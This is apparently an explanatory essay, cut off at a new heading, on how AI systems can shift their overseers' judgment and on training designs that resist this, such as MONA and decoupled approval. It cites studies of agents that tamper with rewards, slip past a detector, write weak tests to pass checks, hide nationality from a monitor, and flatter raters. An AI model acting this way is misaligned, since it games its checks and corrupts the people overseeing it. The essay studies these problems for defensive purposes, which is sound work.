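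Suppose the assistant can either plan the user's week or flatter them. The user would normally rate planning at 6 and flattery at 3, but flattery puts them in a good mood that adds 5 to whatever they rate next. In ordinary training, flattery earns 3 + 5 = 8, more than planning's 6. Suppose instead that the assistant uses decoupled approval and flatters the user half the time. The good mood then adds 2.5 on average to the rating of either query, so planning averages 8.5 and flattery 5.5. Planning is still rated 3 points higher, so training favors it.

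The observed rating of a query *k* is δ(*k*) + *c*, where δ(*k*) is the rating the person would normally give and *c* is the change caused by the system's action. Because the system draws its action and its query independently, *c* is as likely to accompany one query as another, so it makes training noisier without pushing it toward any particular action. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is the same as it would be without tampering if the influence raises all ratings equally.

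The test of the method used a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw to give itself a better score. The approval came from a program that was not designed to penalize tampering. Where the table gives two figures, they are for two learning algorithms, policy gradients and Q-learning.

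| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18%, 26% | 13.4, 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | 6%, 12% | 13.7, 11.9 |
| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so a rate of about 6% probably reflects accidents. Most of the improvement came from training on approval one step at a time, even without decoupling. Agents trained that way tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to an apple, but did not go looking for them. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which let it tamper undetected in 46% of episodes.

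The better decoupled agent scored about 7% less than the agent with unalterable rewards. The gap is small, but each figure averages only two training runs, and no people gave ratings. Uesato and colleagues expect people to find decoupled queries harder to rate, because raters have to imagine the results of actions the agent doesn't take.

The method can fail when an action raises its own rating more than the ratings of other actions. Suppose flattery makes the user value flattery instead of improving their mood, adding 8 points to their rating of it and nothing to their rating of planning. If the assistant flatters them a share *p* of the time, their ratings of flattery average 3 + 8*p*, which exceeds planning's 6 when *p* is above 37.5%. Training then makes flattery more common, which raises its rating further. If *p* starts below 37.5%, training makes flattery rarer. Uesato and colleagues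 suspect that decoupling may still work if such actions are rare enough.

An overseer's standards often shift in this way. Dennis, the tax rater, came to prefer confident answers because he had read so many of them, and he did not become more generous toward cautious ones. Decoupling also offers less protection when the output is text. Someone can rate a plan to delete files before anyone deletes them, but they have to read a chatbot's reply to rate it. The reply can therefore persuade the rater even if the system never sends it to a user.

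Even where the proof applies, decoupled approval does not limit how much the AI influences the overseer. The assistant in the first example gains nothing by flattering its user, but as long as it still does so half the time, the user's ratings are too high.

### Rewarding a forecast instead of a result

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, gives the job of looking ahead to the overseer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train a system to choose the action *a* in state *s* that maximizes

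*r*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ₐ(*s*, *a*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the immediate reward and *r*ₐ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later, made without seeing how things turn out. An ordinary system would instead add up all the future rewards it expects.

Suppose an AI running coach opens with either an honest fitness assessment or a pep talk, then proposes a training plan. The runner gives the assessment 5 points and the plan that follows it 6. She gives the pep talk 3, but it makes her so ambitious that she gives the next plan 10. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore favors the pep talk, by 13 points to 11. Under MONA, a professional trainer forecasts how useful each opening will be, giving the assessment 6 and the pep talk 2. These scores are added to the runner's ratings of the openings, so the assessment is favored by 11 to 5. The trainer does not need to know that pep talks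 inflate later ratings, because those ratings no longer count toward the choice of opening.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in two tasks with two steps each. In the first task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another language model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests so simple that a bad program could pass them. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on separate tests it had not seen.

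In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It described a Welsh woman with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. Given the same application with her nationality changed to English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. With MONA, the model did not use nationality and scored about as well as is possible without it.

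MONA stops working if the approval depends on what actually happens. In another version of the loan task, approval depended on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. Although the copy could not learn or cooperate, the model in training learned to sway it with the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again.

The main drawback of MONA is that a system trained with it cannot learn good strategies that its overseer would not recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that top players first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer forecasting the move's results would probably have discouraged it. In early 2025, the researchers thought the risks from existing systems were too limited to justify accepting this drawback.

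MONA also depends on good forecasts, which may be hard to produce. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used a small grid world from the original study, where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. According to the original project's data, agents cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary reinforcement learning and never under MONA with perfect forecasts. When Heath replaced the perfect forecasts with a trained classifier's, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, down from 99.9%.

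This result may exaggerate the loss in performance, because Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study. It is also weak evidence of safety, since an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat. Heath did not repeat the programming or loan tasks, and newer tests of MONA on language models seem to be rare.

### Persuasion in a single step

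MONA removes the reward for influence that benefits the system later, but a system can still gain by persuading whoever gives the current approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove both points with a causal diagram, showing that under MONA the system has an incentive to control the present state, reward and approval, but not later ones. They acknowledge that MONA cannot fix sycophancy, because a chatbot can flatter someone in one reply.

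Suppose the runner makes the forecast herself, right after the pep talk. She is convinced she can run a marathon by spring, so she gives the pep talk 10 for its future value. Adding its immediate reward of 3 brings it to 13 points, more than the assessment's 11. The coach learns the same behavior as under ordinary reinforcement learning, even though it optimizes only for the current step. Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem in their formal model, where the AI gains from influencing Bob even over a single step if he judges it afterward.

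Much of the evidence that models learn to sway raters comes from single-step tasks. In the study by Wen and colleagues, each person judged one answer or program at a time, so a design that removes rewards from later steps would have made no difference.

When developers divide a task into steps, Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. This should help with long computer tasks, where a step may be a single command. It is less promising for conversation, because even a short reply can mislead. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that letting a system explain its action before the overseer rates it can make this kind of cheating more likely. The explanation may help the overseer understand the action, but training will also reward explanations that merely sound good.

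### Ignoring reward that passes through the person

Path-specific objectives remove a particular causal route to reward, whether that route has one step or many. In the earlier example, a woman clicked on 50% of a recommender's angry posts, but would have clicked on only 30% of them if calm posts had shaped her mood instead.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* proposes using the second kind of figure as the training score:

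score of action *a* = *U*(*a*, *Z*_d)

*U* is the usual reward, and *Z*_d is the state the person would have been in if the system had taken some default action *d*. Everything else responds to *a* as it normally would. If the woman would click on 40% of calm posts and 50% of angry ones, an ordinary recommender chooses angry posts. With calm posts as the default, a path-specific objective scores angry posts at 30%, the rate at which she would click on them in the state calm posts would have left her in, so the recommender chooses calm ones.

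Designers must first decide which parts of the world to protect in this way. The paper calls a part "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to cause harm by changing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example.

In one example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts, but someone is standing on the shortest path. The robot gets 1 point for going the long way around and 10 for pushing the person into the river and taking the short path. A path-specific objective treats the person as still standing there, so the robot has no reason to push them and goes the long way. But if the person falls in on their own, or the robot knocks them in by accident, the robot will take the short path. Similarly, a recommender would not try to make someone angry, but if its posts had made them angry by accident, it could then exploit that anger.

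The paper also tests the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues built. The method slowed the change in users' interests without meaningfully reducing the recommender's accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Users' interests still changed, because seeing any topic made users more interested in it. Even random recommendations had this effect, but an accurate recommender had a larger one because it showed people the same topics more often.

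A path-specific objective therefore stops a system from seeking to change people, but does not limit the changes it causes unintentionally. The objective is safe only if those changes are mostly harmless, a property the paper calls stability. The researchers suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand competing pressures. The standards of a rater who reads one model's answers all day may be less stable.

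The method also requires designers to know how someone would have responded in a state they were never in. Designers generally cannot learn this from experiments when there are several steps, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. The recommender penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested relies on similar estimates.

Raters pose another problem because an answer has to affect their beliefs before they can judge it. For example, a rater who reads a clear explanation of a tax rule should become more likely to approve a correct answer. If designers blocked every effect that answers have on ratings through raters' beliefs, the ratings would be useless. Designers would have to block the effect on raters' standards while keeping the effect on their understanding, and the two may be hard to separate.

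### Capping how far preferences may move

Kanwal and Tran take a different approach in *Constructive Alignment*. They accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and propose limiting the total. Let Δₜ be the distance at step *t* between the person's average preferences under the system and under a baseline. The system may use a policy only if

Σ Δₜ ≤ *B* and Δₜ ≤ δₘₐₓ at every step

*B* is a budget for the whole period, and δₘₐₓ is a cap at each step. The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an AI tutor, it could be how a student's preferences would develop with a human tutor.

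Suppose a man's interest in politics would stay at 3 on a 10-point scale under the baseline. A recommender raises it to 4 and then to 5, where it stays for another step. The distances from the baseline are 1, 2 and 2, for a total of 5. This is acceptable with a budget of 6 and a cap of 2. But if his interest stays at 5 for one more step, the total reaches 7 and exceeds the budget. A lasting change keeps using up the budget, even if the man is glad of it.

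Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how quickly preferences change, but it limits their distance from the baseline, so the man could move the full 2 points in one step. The formula also compares averages, so if a recommender were equally likely to raise someone's interest by 4 points or lower it by 4, the average would not change and the recommender would use none of its budget.

Unlike the other three designs, bounded influence limits both side effects and influence the system has learned to seek. But it does not remove the reason to seek influence. If each extra point of interest in politics earns the recommender ten more clicks, it still benefits from every point the limits allow. Setting the budget to zero would remove that reason, but Carroll and colleagues found that a ban on all influence often leaves the system no option except to do nothing.

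The limits also apply to preferences but not beliefs, so they would not stop a system from convincing a rater that a wrong answer was right. Kanwal and Tran propose a separate rule that a system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. Applying this rule requires a reliable way to recognize those errors. Kanwal and Tran report no experiments and leave the distance measure, the baseline and both limits for others to choose, so it is unknown how much capability a system would lose.

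### Why a range of voltages is easier to set

Some brain stimulators let patients adjust the current within limits set by a clinician. Suppose Synofzik had let the man in Tübingen choose any setting from 2 to 3 volts. He might always have chosen 3, but he could not have reached 4 without asking someone whose mood the current did not affect. Like bounded influence, such a range limits the effects of a person's wishes without changing the wishes themselves.

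A clinician can set the range because voltage is a known physical quantity. They can try several settings, watch the patient at each, and rule out the harmful ones. The same voltage can still affect mood differently in two patients, or in one patient over time, as it did in the Dutch patient. But his doctors always knew how much current he was receiving.

Influence through language has no agreed unit of measurement. A developer could limit the length of messages, which is easy to measure and might reduce persuasion. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters once it had to write as briefly and slowly as people do. But two messages of the same length can have very different effects, and a short answer can mislead by leaving out a warning.

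The alternative is to measure how much people change, but the result depends on the measure. Suppose one user's chance of choosing a conspiracy video over a news report rises from 1% to 10%, and another's rises from 50% to 59%. Both increases are 9 percentage points, but under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions that Kanwal and Tran suggest, the first change is more than five times as large as the second (0.032 against 0.006). A limit of 0.01 would forbid the first change but allow the second. Also, a clinician can set the voltage before the patient feels anything, but a developer can only try to predict a change in someone's preferences or measure it afterwards.

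Unlike a conventional stimulator, an AI system that gains from influence could learn forms of it that the developer's measure misses. The apple-collecting agent similarly learned to move the blocks slowly enough to escape the detector. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining detectors with training that does not reward tampering, so that a system at least gains nothing from tampering the detector misses. For the same reason, a cap on influence should be combined with training that does not reward influence.

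## Using judgments formed without the system's influence

Even if training does not reward influence, a developer still needs something to compare the overseers' judgment with to check whether it has changed. Doctors can switch off a stimulator and ask the patient again, but a developer can't switch off the effects of a conversation. The developer could instead ask the same overseer again after a break from the system, ask someone who has never used it, or apply a standard that people wrote before they used it.

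### Asking again after a break

Dennis, the tax rater, has spent six months reading one model's confident answers. His employer could test whether time away restores the raters' old standards:

1. Before they see the model, all the raters judge 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones.
2. After six months of rating, they judge a new set of equal difficulty.
3. The employer randomly picks half of them to do other work for a month, while the rest carry on.
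4. Everyone judges a third set.

Suppose the raters approve 30% of the wrong answers on the first day and 50% after six months. A month later, those who took the break approve 42%, and those who carried on still approve 50%. With enough raters, the 8-point difference is good evidence that the break changed their judgment, because they were randomly assigned to take it or carry on. The other 12 points of the original increase could be influence that outlasted the break, or could come from boredom with the test or anything else that happened during the six months. Only a comparison group that had rated a different model could rule out those other causes.

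The first-day test is essential because a break reveals only the influence that depends on continued use. If Dennis approves half of the wrong answers both before and after his month away, he may always have been that lenient, or the model may have changed him in a way that a month does not undo. For the same reason, switching off X's algorithm could miss a lasting shift in users' views.

The effects of a stimulator usually fade within hours, but beliefs and memories can last much longer. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people five to ten months after a persuasive conversation, most of its effect had gone, but this does not show how soon it faded. Few employers would pay raters to stay away for five months. Some beliefs may not fade at all. If the model has convinced Dennis that an expense is deductible, he may keep believing it until he looks up the rule.

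### Skills that decline with use

Using an AI system may also make people worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen. The tool switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

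In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterward, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the tool. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The doctors may have become used to waiting for the tool to mark a polyp. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, mentions an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when such a tool was on. But she warns that the patients differed before and after, and that adjusting for age and sex may not have fully corrected for this. The study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation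 as a possible explanation. Its search found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills this way.

If the loss is real, unaided judgment is a misleading baseline. Suppose a hospital tests a tool that its doctors have used for months, and they find adenomas in 28% of patients with it and 22% without it. The tool seems to add 6 percentage points, but the same doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI in this way. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had already used AI.

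In a Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI tool, then with one, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
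|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting rate. When Budzyń and colleagues measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the tool. If so, a break from the tool would make the comparison fairer.

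However, the Norwegian results don't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows for anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. The tool also didn't improve their detection rate, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a decline.

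An employer can test whether raters have lost skill or changed their standards by asking them to mark any errors they see before they decide whether to approve an answer. Suppose Dennis, a rater, approves 50 wrong answers. If he failed to mark the error in 40 of them, he mostly has trouble finding errors. If he marked it in 40 and approved them anyway, he has probably stopped minding those errors. More training might help with the first problem but not the second.

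### Whether overseers notice a change

An experiment by Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, suggests that overseers may not know whether their judgment has changed, so asking them may be unreliable, though it would be much easier than collecting judgments formed without the system's influence. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI replies and picked the better one in each pair. After some of the choices, a new page showed the reply they had picked and asked them to explain why. In four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading stating that they had selected it.

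Participants did not report the swap in 182 of the 200 trials (91%), and 39 of the 50 participants never reported one. One participant chose a reply that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page showed a reply that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

In 34.5% of the trials, the written reasons fit the reply the participant had originally chosen, so the 91% figure doesn't show how often people changed their minds. These participants may have skimmed the page, or noticed the swap and not bothered to object. The reasons fit the swapped reply in 21% of the trials and were too vague to classify in 35.5%. Language models did most of this sorting, although Wu also reports a manual check. Participants saw only one reply when they explained their choice, so raters who can still see both might do better.

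The experiment is also only indirect evidence about gradual influence. Wu's participants failed to notice a false record of a choice they had just made, whereas Dennis's standard moved over six months. A slow change would probably be even harder to notice, but Wu did not test this. Wu cites earlier experiments in which undetected swaps affected people's voting intentions and their later choices between faces. Accepting a false record may therefore change a person's judgment.

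This matters for any safeguard that shows people what they used to think, such as the confrontation that Meier and D'Sa propose for patients. If an AI assistant summarized a reviewer's past decisions, the reviewer might accept a mistake in the summary as their own view. Developers should keep the original records where the system cannot edit them.

Ordinary checks on the training data may not reveal the problem either. Wu trained reward models after randomly reversing some of the human choices. Reversing 10% of them reduced a small model's accuracy on test comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points. But reversing about a sixth of them halved that model's average difference in score between preferred and rejected replies, and reversing a third did the same in a larger model. A developer who watched only accuracy could miss many unreliable ratings.

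### The legal duty to enable awareness

The EU's AI Act relies partly on overseers knowing their own weaknesses. *Article 14*, which covers human oversight, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification. In July 2026, the European Union postponed that date to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duty will start on August 2, 2028, for AI that is a safety component in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

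Even then, the provider only has to make awareness possible. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when overseers recognize automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

Awareness may also do little to improve judgment. Nine of Wu's participants reported no swaps during the task but described them in a questionnaire afterward. They may have realized what had happened only when the questionnaire made them think about it, after their answers had been recorded. Automation bias is also narrower than Dennis's problem. He could read every answer carefully and pass a quiz on overreliance while still using a standard that the model had changed.

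A regulator could instead ask for a measured result, such as the share of planted errors that overseers catch before they start using a system and again after six months. This requirement would be harder to satisfy with a warning label, though the result would not show why the overseers' performance had changed.

Article 14 contains a stronger rule for remote biometric identification. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people must verify it separately, unless lawmakers consider this disproportionate in areas such as policing or border control. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. But if both have learned to accept the same kinds of false match through years of using the same system, the figure could be as high as 10%. The rule requires both people to have competence, training and authority, but doesn't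 require either to be new to the system.

### Asking someone who has not used the system

An unexposed evaluator judges a system's work without having been subject to its influence. Dennis's employer could hire 40 people with tax training and randomly assign 20 to rate the model for six months while the other 20 check answers written by accountants. Then all 40 would judge the same 400 answers, half of them wrong, without knowing who or what wrote them.

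Random assignment matters because new recruits may differ from people who have stayed in the job for six months. Raters who dislike the model may quit, so those who remain would favor it more even if it had not changed anyone's judgment.

Suppose the exposed raters approve 60% of the answers and the unexposed raters 45%. If individual approval rates within each group have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 6 points. The 15-point gap is therefore strong evidence that the two kinds of work had different effects on the raters' judgment. It does not show which group judges better, because very different changes can produce the same gap:

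| | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | All answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed raters | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Exposed raters, if the model taught them tax rules | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| | | | |
| Unexposed raters | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Exposed raters, if the model made them lenient | 80% | 40% | 60% |

To tell these cases apart, the employer has to know which answers are correct. Often nobody does, which may be why the developer needed raters. The disagreements still show which answers are most worth researching. If experts studied 50 answers that the exposed raters tended to approve and the unexposed raters tended to reject, and found 35 correct, the exposed group would probably have learned something. If only 10 were correct, its standards would probably have slipped.

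The employer could give the unexposed raters a tax manual so that they don't reject correct answers out of ignorance. Supplying the missing knowledge is harder when it concerns the project itself. Suppose an AI agent has written a large program over three months while an engineer reviewed its work. A newcomer might object to a strange design that the engineer knows is necessary. The newcomer could read the documentation, but the agent may have written that too, in which case reading it would expose the newcomer to the agent's influence.

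### When one answer is enough to persuade

The model could still influence judgments even if the gap between the groups were zero. Suppose both groups approve 40% of the wrong answers. Six months with the model may have made no difference, but each wrong answer may be convincing enough to mislead anyone who reads it. The raters in the study by Wen and colleagues were misled this way without having spent months with the model.

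To measure this effect, the employer could show another group only the conclusion of each answer, such as "this expense is deductible", and have them look up the rule in a manual. People who read the full answers would need the same manual and the same amount of time, because looking up the rule also helps people catch wrong conclusions. If the group that saw only the conclusions approved 15% of the wrong ones, compared with 40% in the group that read the full answers, the explanations may account for much of the difference.

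Hiding the explanations removes some that help people recognize correct answers. If the group without them also approved 30 percentage points fewer correct answers, its lower approval of wrong ones would be less impressive. This method works poorly when the text itself is what people need to evaluate. For example, nobody can judge from a one-line summary of a chatbot's reply whether the reply comforted someone well.

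Unexposed evaluators are also hard to keep. If raters' standards begin to drift after a month, a developer who wants fresh judgments all year needs 12 groups of people. Some raters may also use the same model at home, or a competitor's model with a similar style. A developer can ask raters about this and exclude the heaviest users, but those who remain may be unusually suspicious of AI, which would bias the comparison in the other direction.

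### Standards written in advance

A written standard stays the same even if the overseer tires or gradually comes to like a confident tone. Before Dennis sees any of the model's answers, he and his employer could agree on a rule that an answer must mention every condition that could change the amount of tax owed. They would then collect 100 answers that break it. Suppose he approves 20 of these in his first week and 55 when he judges them again six months later, mixed with enough other answers that he is unlikely to remember them.

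His approvals have clearly moved away from the rule. This doesn't prove that he has become a worse judge, because the rule may have been too strict. Taxpayers may ignore answers with ten conditions, and he may have learned which conditions matter. Nor does it prove that the model caused the change, since he might have grown impatient with long answers in any job. The rule provides a fixed standard that he can't change without someone noticing.

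Dennis's interpretation of the rule can still drift. He might come to think that a condition "could change the amount" only if the change was large. The employer should therefore store examples with the rule, including the verdict on each and the reasons for it. If Dennis later applies the same rule to 50 stored examples and his verdict differs from the stored one on 12 of them, his interpretation has changed.

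Advance directives in medicine are similar, in that they record what a person wants in case they later cannot decide. Under the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales, an adult can refuse a treatment in advance, and the refusal takes effect if they lose capacity. They can change the refusal for as long as they have capacity. The refusal doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something they did not anticipate has happened and would have affected their decision.

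AI developers publish documents that could be used in a similar way, such as Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) and OpenAI's Model Spec. The constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes the values and behavior the company intends for its general-access Claude models. According to the web version, it is the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude and directly shapes the models' behavior through training. If raters began to reward something the constitution advises against, Anthropic could use the document to notice the conflict.

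An advance directive takes effect at a fairly clear point, when the patient loses capacity. Developers reach no such point, because someone whose standards a model has shifted can still understand and weigh information, much as Ruth can with her stimulator on. The text therefore has authority over that person only because the company has decided to keep it in force, and the company can reverse that decision.

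*Claude's Constitution* also can't serve as a record of what people thought before they used Claude. Its list of authors includes "several Claude models", and according to The Decoder, Anthropic sought input from earlier versions of Claude as well as from experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology. This isn't evidence that the models slanted the text in their own favor, and they may have found real mistakes. But anyone who wanted a standard that Claude hadn't influenced would have to find an older one or ask people who hadn't used Claude.

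The text also leaves readers a lot to interpret, including words such as "virtue" and "wisdom". A reader's sense of what is wise may change after a year of conversations with Claude, so stored examples would help even more here than with tax answers.

### Who may revise the text

A standard that nobody can change will preserve its early mistakes. Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that parts of its thinking may later look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong", and that it intends to revise the document. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes this passage and adds that the constitution, and much discussion of it, will spread through the data used to train later models. A mistake may therefore keep some influence after Anthropic has corrected the official version.

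But revisions can also introduce the influence the text was supposed to resist. Suppose the people in charge of a standard use the model every day and decide after a year that the standard's rule about warnings is too strict. They may have learned that the warnings don't help anyone, or they may have changed in the same way as Dennis. They can't tell which from how confident they are, or from the fact that they all agree, since they have all used the same model.

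The *Open Problems* post proposes that Anthropic always consult Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, and the latest version of Claude Opus about any change, and announce publicly if it overrides either of them. The announcement would help because outsiders could examine the disagreement. Consulting Claude is a riskier way to protect against its influence, since it would give Claude a regular say in the standard people use to judge it. Askell has probably spent more time with Claude than most people have, so she would bring experience, but her judgment would not be independent of Claude's influence.

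A company could instead test a proposed revision on stored cases. Suppose it has 500 cases with verdicts from before anyone used the model, and the new text would reverse 40 of those verdicts. People who have not used the model receive both versions, along with the reasons and evidence for the change. If they prefer the new verdict in 35 of the 40 cases, the revisers have probably learned something they can explain to others. If they prefer it in only 5, the company should not adopt the change until it finds out what the revisers know that the evidence left out.

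If 38 of the 40 new verdicts demand less of the model, the company has more reason to suspect that the revisers have become lenient, though the changes may still be right, because early rules are often too cautious. Changes that are easy to explain are also more likely to pass the test, so it could block improvements that depend on long experience. Keeping the old text in force during a trial of the new one would reduce the harm from a wrong decision either way.

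Joe Carlsmith, another lead author, suggested in a talk at Yale that official democratic processes might one day scrutinize such documents (Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). That would take the decision away from a small group of people who work with the model all day. But many voters may also use the model and ask it to explain the proposed changes. Publishing every earlier version, with the reasons people gave at the time, would let voters compare the model's explanation with a record it did not write.

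## Independent reviewers, human and artificial

Someone has to apply a written standard, and people who use a model every day may no longer be the best choice. Psychiatry has a similar problem with brain surgery, because a surgeon may be too keen to operate and a patient's illness may affect their consent. The law in England and Wales therefore requires people outside the treating team to check some of these decisions.

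### Who certifies consent to brain surgery

Under section 57 of the *Mental Health Act 1983*, surgeons may not normally destroy brain tissue to treat a mental disorder unless the patient consents and three outsiders appointed by the health regulator certify that the consent is valid. One is a doctor who is not in charge of the patient's care, and the other two are not doctors. They must confirm that the patient can understand the nature, purpose and likely effects of the operation. The doctor must also certify that the operation is appropriate, after consulting a nurse and one other professional involved in the patient's treatment.

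The Care Quality Commission (CQC), the regulator for England, says section 57 does not cover DBS. Pugh, Aziz and colleagues (2018), in *Deep brain stimulation and revising the Mental Health Act*, point out that doctors could therefore lawfully use DBS to treat a mental disorder without the patient's consent and, for the first three months, without independent approval. They find this unacceptable for an experimental treatment with serious risks.

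The Care Quality Commission wanted to extend section 57 of the Mental Health Act to deep brain stimulation, but Pugh and colleagues argue that its emergency exceptions would be too broad. The exceptions let doctors give a reversible, non-hazardous treatment without consent if it is immediately necessary to stop a patient from behaving violently. Implanting electrodes is hazardous, but switching on the current in someone who already has them might not be, so doctors could use the device to control people's behavior. Pugh and colleagues would allow emergency stimulation only to save a patient's life or prevent a serious deterioration.

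They also think the section 57 test assesses the wrong thing, because a patient may understand everything about the treatment while the current changes how much each fact matters to them. Pugh and colleagues would use the test from the Mental Capacity Act, which also covers whether the patient can weigh the information. They suggest discussing the patient's reasons several times, before and during treatment, and involving people such as patient advocates.

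Parliament has since adopted the broader test for treatments that section 57 covers. The *Mental Health Act 2025* replaces the wording about understanding with "has capacity to consent to". It also requires the clinician in charge to consider the patient's past and present wishes and values, and the independent doctor to certify that the clinician did so. But its sections on treatment do not mention DBS.

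The 2025 Act received royal assent on December 18, 2025, but most of it was not in force by mid-2026. The sections that took effect in February deal with other matters, such as moving detained people to hospital. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* gives no timetable for the rest, and the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) warns that full implementation may take ten years.

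The new test would still miss some of the changes that worry Pugh and colleagues. Ruth can weigh the risks of cancer surgery whether her stimulator is on or off, so she would pass in both states. A reviewer who knew what she had wanted before she received the stimulator would be more likely to notice the change.

### Four conditions for a useful check

The section 57 check is useful because the certifiers have no stake in the operation, consult staff who know the patient, and can prevent the operation by refusing to sign. Their own judgment also can't be affected by the operation, since it changes only the patient's brain, so the law does not need to mention this condition.

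Even in medicine, it can be hard to find reviewers who are both independent and knowledgeable. The people who understand a treatment best are often those who provide it, and some have financial ties to its manufacturers. Aziz, a neurosurgeon, declared that he was a paid consultant for three companies. The paper argues for stricter safeguards, so these ties are hardly a reason to dismiss it, but they show why a regulator might not want the leading experts on a device to certify its use. Section 57 has the independent doctor consult people who know the patient, so the same person doesn't have to provide both the independence and the knowledge.

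Meeting the conditions on paper does not guarantee a careful review. CQC's *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2024/25* describes how independent doctors review other psychiatric treatments, mainly medication, for patients who cannot or do not consent. The doctors approved 79% of 10,851 treatment plans without change. They changed most of the others and refused to certify about 2%. We cannot tell from these figures whether the reviewers were too lenient, because nobody knows how many of the plans should have been changed. An AI developer could test whether its reviewers are too lenient by mixing known errors into the work they review.

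Reviews can also come too late. Hospitals and other providers canceled 27% of their requests for a second opinion, most often because the patient had already left the hospital. Some of these patients may have been treated for their whole stay without valid consent or an independent review. Delay would be a bigger problem for AI systems that change quickly, such as Cursor's coding model, because outsiders could not examine every version before people used it.

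With AI, the hardest condition to meet is that reviewers be free of the system's influence. Reviewers in medicine meet this condition automatically, since a nurse can spend years with a patient without receiving any of the patient's stimulation. But an engineer usually learns about an AI agent's work by reading its code, plans and explanations, all of which can influence the engineer. Someone who avoids this influence may know too little to judge the work.

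### A second model that advises the user

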